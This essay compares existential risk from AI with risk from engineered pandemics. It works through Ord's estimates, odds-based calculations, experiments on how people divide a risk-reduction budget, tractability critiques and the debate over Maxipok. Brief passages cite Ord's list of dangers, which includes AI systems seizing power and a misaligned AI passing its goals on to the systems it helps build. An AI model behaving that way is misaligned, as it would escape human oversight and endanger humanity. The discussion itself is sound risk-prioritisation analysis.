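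In 2025, an organisation called Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the likelihood would be twice as high if a later trial found a fivefold improvement in skills. Models have improved greatly since the 2025 trial, so the lowered estimates may already be out of date.

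Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for several layers of defence after scientists showed that AI could be used to produce novel viruses. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users hiding their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These reports are evidence that the capability is growing and that some people want it, but they do not establish how much the risk of an existential catastrophe has risen.

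The same capability can also reduce biological risk. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon. Katelyn Jetelina's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) describes AI changing public health work and outbreak surveillance. These benefits are plausible, but neither article estimates how much they lower the risk. Ord favours better air filtration and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. Both would help against natural and engineered pandemics, so they would also reduce the harm that AI could do through biology.

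A pandemic engineered with AI could fall under either AI or engineered pandemics in Ord's table. If two percentage points of risk were counted under both, the two entries would combine to about 11%, instead of the 13% that the product rule gives.

The evidence on nuclear war describes mechanisms but doesn't include forecasts like those for epidemics. 80,000 Hours argues that competition over AI could worsen tensions between the United States and China and make war more likely. Militaries may also feel pressure to build AI into nuclear command systems, although AI can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Tense relations could in turn lead countries to neglect safety in order to develop AI faster.

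### Why the order of events matters

When one event can change the risks that follow, the order of events matters, unlike with independent risks. AI might help people design pathogens years before it provides a good defence, in which case biological risk would rise before it fell. A war in the meantime could slow AI development or drive the survivors to race to build AI.

Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk at the moment it first builds AI more capable than itself. Other causes pose another 10% risk, spread evenly over the century, but AI that goes well would end those other risks. If the moment comes halfway through the century, humanity faces only a 5% risk from other causes, and its chance of surviving the century is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If AI had no effect on the other risks, the chance would be 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%.

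In this example, removing one percentage point of other risk from the first half of the century raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points. Removing a point from the second half has no effect, because by then AI has either ended the other risks or destroyed humanity's future. Delaying advanced AI by ten years exposes humanity to one more point of risk from other causes, so it improves the chance of survival only if it cuts AI risk from 10% to about 9% or lower. If successful AI would leave the other risks unchanged, delay would not increase humanity's exposure to them, and any reduction in AI risk would improve the chance of survival.

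## Choosing between AI risk and other risks

Ord estimates existential risk at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Comparing these probabilities makes eliminating AI risk three times as important, while comparing the odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 29, makes it 3.2 times as important. The two methods nearly agree here, but the gap between them grows quickly if AI risk is higher. The table below shows the results for AI risks of 50% and 90%, keeping Ord's other estimates and treating all the risks as independent.

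| AI risk | Gain from eliminating AI risk | Gain from eliminating pandemic risk | Ratio of gains | Simple ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 3.2 | 3 |
| 50% | 45.6 points | 1.6 points | 29 | 15 |
| 90% | 82.2 points | 0.3 points | 261 | 27 |

The ratio climbs so steeply because a higher AI risk leaves more to remove and also adds to the background risk for pandemic work.

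Nobody can eliminate either risk, so the ratios alone do not determine where to spend money. Suppose a biosecurity programme would remove a tenth of pandemic risk. To match it, an AI programme would have to remove 3.1% of AI risk if that risk is 10%, 0.34% if it is 50%, and 0.04% if it is 90%. The required reductions are small at the higher levels, but if the AI programme would achieve nothing, biosecurity would be the better choice even at 90%, although it would do only a ninth as much good as at 10%.

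People's estimates of AI risk are also likely to be related to how easy they think the risk is to reduce. Someone who puts the risk at 90% because they think controlling advanced AI is nearly impossible should expect most AI safety projects to fail. Someone who gives the same estimate because they think companies are careless might expect regulation to achieve a lot, which would give them a much stronger reason to work on AI risk.

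### Recent estimates of AI risk

Ord's recent statements suggest he is still closest to the 10% row. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said the case for AI risk was "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, and that AI poses the most risk of any threat at the moment. He did not give a number. He also thought progress might stall, or that aligning AI might not turn out to be so hard.

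In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. His 2020 estimate used a different definition, but the 2038 median implies a much higher chance of such AI by 2120 than the 50% he used then. If that chance is close to 100%, and Ord still gives a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, AI risk would be nearly 20%. By the odds rule, eliminating it would be about seven times as important as eliminating pandemic risk.

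That calculation is an extrapolation, and Ord may have changed the 20% figure too. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, taken from the same interview, he said that AI's contribution to its own development now looks "somewhat safer" than the sudden process people once imagined, because progress is more gradual and people have more chances to notice problems. But he warned that AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and that a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it helps build.

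Some AI safety researchers give higher figures. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, which matches the middle row. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His figure is a minimum and covers a much shorter period than Ord's century, so his view implies a higher risk than the 10% row. Both researchers' figures are for human extinction, so their figures for existential catastrophe should be at least as high.

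Such estimates are guesses, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks them as numbers that people make up when the question has too many strands to keep in mind. But anyone dividing a budget between AI and pandemics relies on some view of the two risks, even if they never write it down. Some conclusions also need very little precision. For example, if a pandemic catastrophe has a 1 in 30 chance, eliminating AI risk is more important whenever AI risk is above 1 in 30.

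The odds rule requires care when combining different people's estimates. Suppose someone thinks that AI risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their overall probability of an AI catastrophe is 50%, so the correct ratio is 29. Averaging the two ratios in the table, 3.2 and 261, would give 132 instead. The average gains also give a ratio of 29, since eliminating AI risk gains 45.6 points on average and eliminating pandemic risk gains 1.6.

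### Adding cost

Elga and colleagues treated the problem as how to divide a fixed budget among risks. Let s be the current probability of surviving a risk, and let a be the increase in that probability from spending the whole budget on it. They assumed that returns are linear, so half the budget buys half the increase. A small amount of money then raises the total probability of survival in proportion to a/s. The best risk to spend on first is therefore the one with the lowest s/a, a ratio they call "complacency".

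In one example, raising the chance of survival from 4% to 9% beats raising it from 40% to 80%, even though the second project removes eight times as many percentage points of risk. The first project is better because it has a lower ratio of starting survival chance to percentage points gained. Its ratio is 4/5, or 0.8, while the second project's is 40/40, or 1.

Spending on a risk raises s, and so raises its ratio. The best plan is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio until it draws level with the next lowest, and then to split further money equally between them. Suppose the budget is $100 million and humanity faces two risks:

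- The chance of surviving risk A is 20%, and the full budget would add 40 points, so the ratio is 0.5.
- The chance of surviving risk B is 40%, and the full budget would add 50 points, so the ratio is 0.8.

The first $30 million should go to A, which raises its ratio to 0.8. Splitting the other $70 million equally gives A $65 million and B $35 million in total. The chance of surviving both risks then rises from 8% to 26.5%. Spending everything on B, where money buys the most percentage points, would raise it to only 18%. An even split would raise it to 26%, so the exact division matters much less than not spending everything on B.

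On Ord's estimates, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth only about 7% more than reducing pandemic risk by one point, so the first dollar should go to biosecurity if it would remove at least 1.07 times as many points there as it would from AI risk. That threshold rises to 1.9 if AI risk is 50% and to 9.7 if it is 90%. Differences in how much risk projects remove per dollar could easily exceed the first two thresholds, and perhaps the third. Anyone who shares Ord's estimates would therefore gain more from finding out which projects work than from refining the estimates.

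Stating these thresholds in percentage points makes the task for biosecurity look easier than it is. Removing 1.07 points of pandemic risk means eliminating almost a third of Ord's estimate for that risk, compared with a tenth of his estimate for AI risk if one point is removed.

### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people follow this rule. In their first experiment, they asked participants to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. The researchers wrote 120 such problems and gave each person six.

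A second experiment gave new participants the same problems, presented in two new ways. One version described the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. The other added the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster. This factor ranks the risks in the same order as s/a, so participants only had to look for the highest number. Across both experiments, 2,072 people from the United States completed the task and passed an attention check.

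Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0, when all the money goes to one risk, to 1.10, when each gets a third, the best allocations in the first experiment averaged 0.83 and participants' allocations averaged 1.03. This comparison appears to use the average allocation for each problem, which would exaggerate the evenness of individual choices. If one person gave everything to the first risk and another gave everything to the second, their average would be an even split between the two.

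The second mistake is clearer. People seem to understand that money should go where it is effective, but not that an improvement is worth more when survival is unlikely to begin with. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the allocations, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for how much money would help. In the first experiment, people's weight on how much money would help was about 80% of the best value, but their weight on the chance of survival was only about a quarter of the best value. In both versions of the second experiment, the weight on survival fell to around a tenth.

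Changing the presentation made little difference. Allocations in the two new versions correlated with those in the original at 0.83 and 0.90. The researchers also found no difference in the mean allocation, but there could not have been one, because every allocation adds up to the same budget. Showing the multiplying factor may have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others.

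Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk. A government choosing between a plan that reduces total risk by 3 points and one that reduces it by 4 would not need to understand the odds rule. Someone would still have to estimate each plan's effect, taking into account how the risks interact.

Officials might behave differently from the participants, who were members of the public with no money at stake, and the researchers recommend repeating the study with policymakers. Returns are also rarely linear in practice. The first $10 million spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the tenth $10 million, so spreading money out is often more sensible than it was in the experiment.

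The risks were also much larger than most of those in Ord's table. The researchers drew the survival probabilities at random from between 1% and 99%, and required that even spending the full budget could not make survival certain. Under that condition, the chance of surviving each risk averages about one in three. Ignoring the chance of survival would do much less harm with risks as small as those in Ord's table.

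### When nobody knows what works

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that when the risks are equally easy to reduce, or we have no idea which is easier, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contributions to total risk. He proposes that individuals then spend their own money where it brings the world's spending closer to that ideal.

If we measure each risk's contribution by the gain from eliminating it, AI would get about 55% of the money and engineered pandemics 17% under Ord's estimates. If AI risk were 50%, the shares would be 92% and 3%. At 90%, AI would get 99% and pandemics less than 0.5%.

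The four critics of Ord's chapter 6 objected that he does not justify the rule. He credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt in an endnote, and the critics traced it to an article in which Cotton-Barratt offers it as a conjecture without proof. The rule does follow from one assumption about returns. Suppose that each doubling of spending cuts a risk by the same fraction, and that this fraction is the same for every risk. If x is the amount already spent on a risk and p is the risk that remains, another dollar raises total survival in proportion to:

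p/(1 − p) × 1/x

The best allocation makes the benefit of an extra dollar equal for every risk, so moving a dollar from one risk to another gains nothing. Spending on each risk must then be proportional to its odds, as in Ord's rule.

The reason to divide money among the risks is that returns diminish. Not knowing how tractable each risk is isn't enough to justify the rule. If returns were linear and we expected a dollar to reduce any risk by the same number of percentage points, all the money should go first to the largest risk.

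The critics also doubted that the risks are equally tractable. They argued that researchers understand biological risk fairly well, and that most remaining obstacles are in engineering, regulation and policy. For AI, researchers lack a precise account of how a catastrophe would happen and disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Since it is hard to solve a problem nobody can describe precisely, the critics thought AI risk was probably less tractable.

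The assumption about doubling makes it possible to test how much this matters. Suppose a given percentage increase in spending reduces pandemic risk by four times as large a fraction as it reduces AI risk. The ideal ratio of AI spending to pandemic spending falls to a quarter of its previous value:

| AI risk | Equal tractability | Pandemic risk four times as tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
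| 50% | 29 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 261 to 1 | 65 to 1 |

On Ord's estimates, the critics' objection is enough to reverse the ranking. If the risk were 50% or more, the difference in tractability would have to be far larger to reverse it.

Since the critics made their argument in 2022, Ord has described ways to reduce AI risk that don't depend on solving the technical problem. He told Wiblin that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Governments might verify such a deal with physical inspections, chips that report their location, or matched cuts in computing power. He noted that during the Cold War, the two sides proved they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half where spy planes could see. A moratorium could backfire, for example if companies kept accumulating chips and raced ahead when it ended.

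These proposals make AI risk look more tractable than it would if technical research were the only option, but they do not show that a given amount of money would bring about an agreement. In the 2025 interview, Ord admitted that it is hard to know how to engage with AI risk and that people like him have offered too few good options. He described four main dangers: AI systems seizing power, people using AI to seize power, AI helping someone build a weapon such as an engineered virus, and people gradually losing influence as AI earns more of the world's income. Some attempts to deal with one danger make others worse.

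"AI risk" may be several problems with separate solutions, which matters when comparing it with pandemics. If the four dangers were independent and contributed equally to Ord's 10%, eliminating one would gain about 2.2 points, less than the 2.8 gained by eliminating engineered pandemics, even though AI would still be the larger risk overall.

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, the critics also suggested spending on resilience, such as secure supplies of food, water and medicine. Resilience could help after many kinds of disaster, including unforeseen ones. It would offer less protection from an AI system that actively prevented recovery, so its value would also fall if AI risk were high.

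### If some futures are better than others

All these comparisons assume that existential catastrophes are equally bad. An AI catastrophe could be less bad than extinction by pandemic if the AI went on to create a civilisation with some value. Ord estimates the risk at 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics. On those figures, the two risks would be equally important if the AI's civilisation were worth two-thirds as much as humanity's future, because only a third of the value would be lost and a third of 10% is 1 in 30. If AI risk were 50%, the civilisation would have to be worth 93% as much.

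The calculations also assume that humanity's future is worth the same in every scenario where it survives. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject this assumption. "Maxipok" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that it leaves out ways of improving the long-term future without changing the chance of survival.

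The longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), describes a hypothetical world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it would be if survival were certain, and with the government it is 95%. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future.

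Their comparison fits into the odds rule. Expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving, so raising either by the same percentage does equal good. Eliminating engineered pandemics multiplies the chance of survival by 30/29, an increase of 3.4%. Making every surviving future 3.4% better would do as much good, whatever the level of AI risk. Eliminating AI risk does as much good as making every surviving future 11% better if the risk is 10%, twice as good if it is 50%, and ten times as good if it is 90%.

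Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this:

- Any reasonably good society might eventually converge on the best one. They reply that a permanent dictator, for instance, could learn what is good and not care.
- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. They reply that there is no similar limit on how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ greatly.
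- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it count. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might divide the resources of space between them. The future could then achieve any share of the best possible value.

Improvements can matter as much as survival only if they also last. MacAskill and Assadi think this century could permanently lock in values, institutions or the distribution of power, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled distant star systems might defend them for ever. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That threshold equals the effect of eliminating the entire direct risk from nuclear war in Ord's table.

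The argument makes a stronger case against treating survival as the only goal than for any particular alternative. The 5% loss in the world government example is an assumption, and we can't easily know whether a law or treaty written today would affect the distant future at all. Estimates of such effects are at least as speculative as estimates of AI risk.

MacAskill and Assadi's argument does more to change which AI work looks valuable than to favour other causes, because many of the decisions they want to influence concern AI. Delaying advanced AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe and give people more time to decide what future they want. But if enforcing the delay required a permanent authoritarian government, the harm could outweigh the benefit. Eliminating a 10% risk would justify accepting a future up to 10% less valuable, and eliminating a 50% risk would justify accepting one up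 to 50% less valuable.
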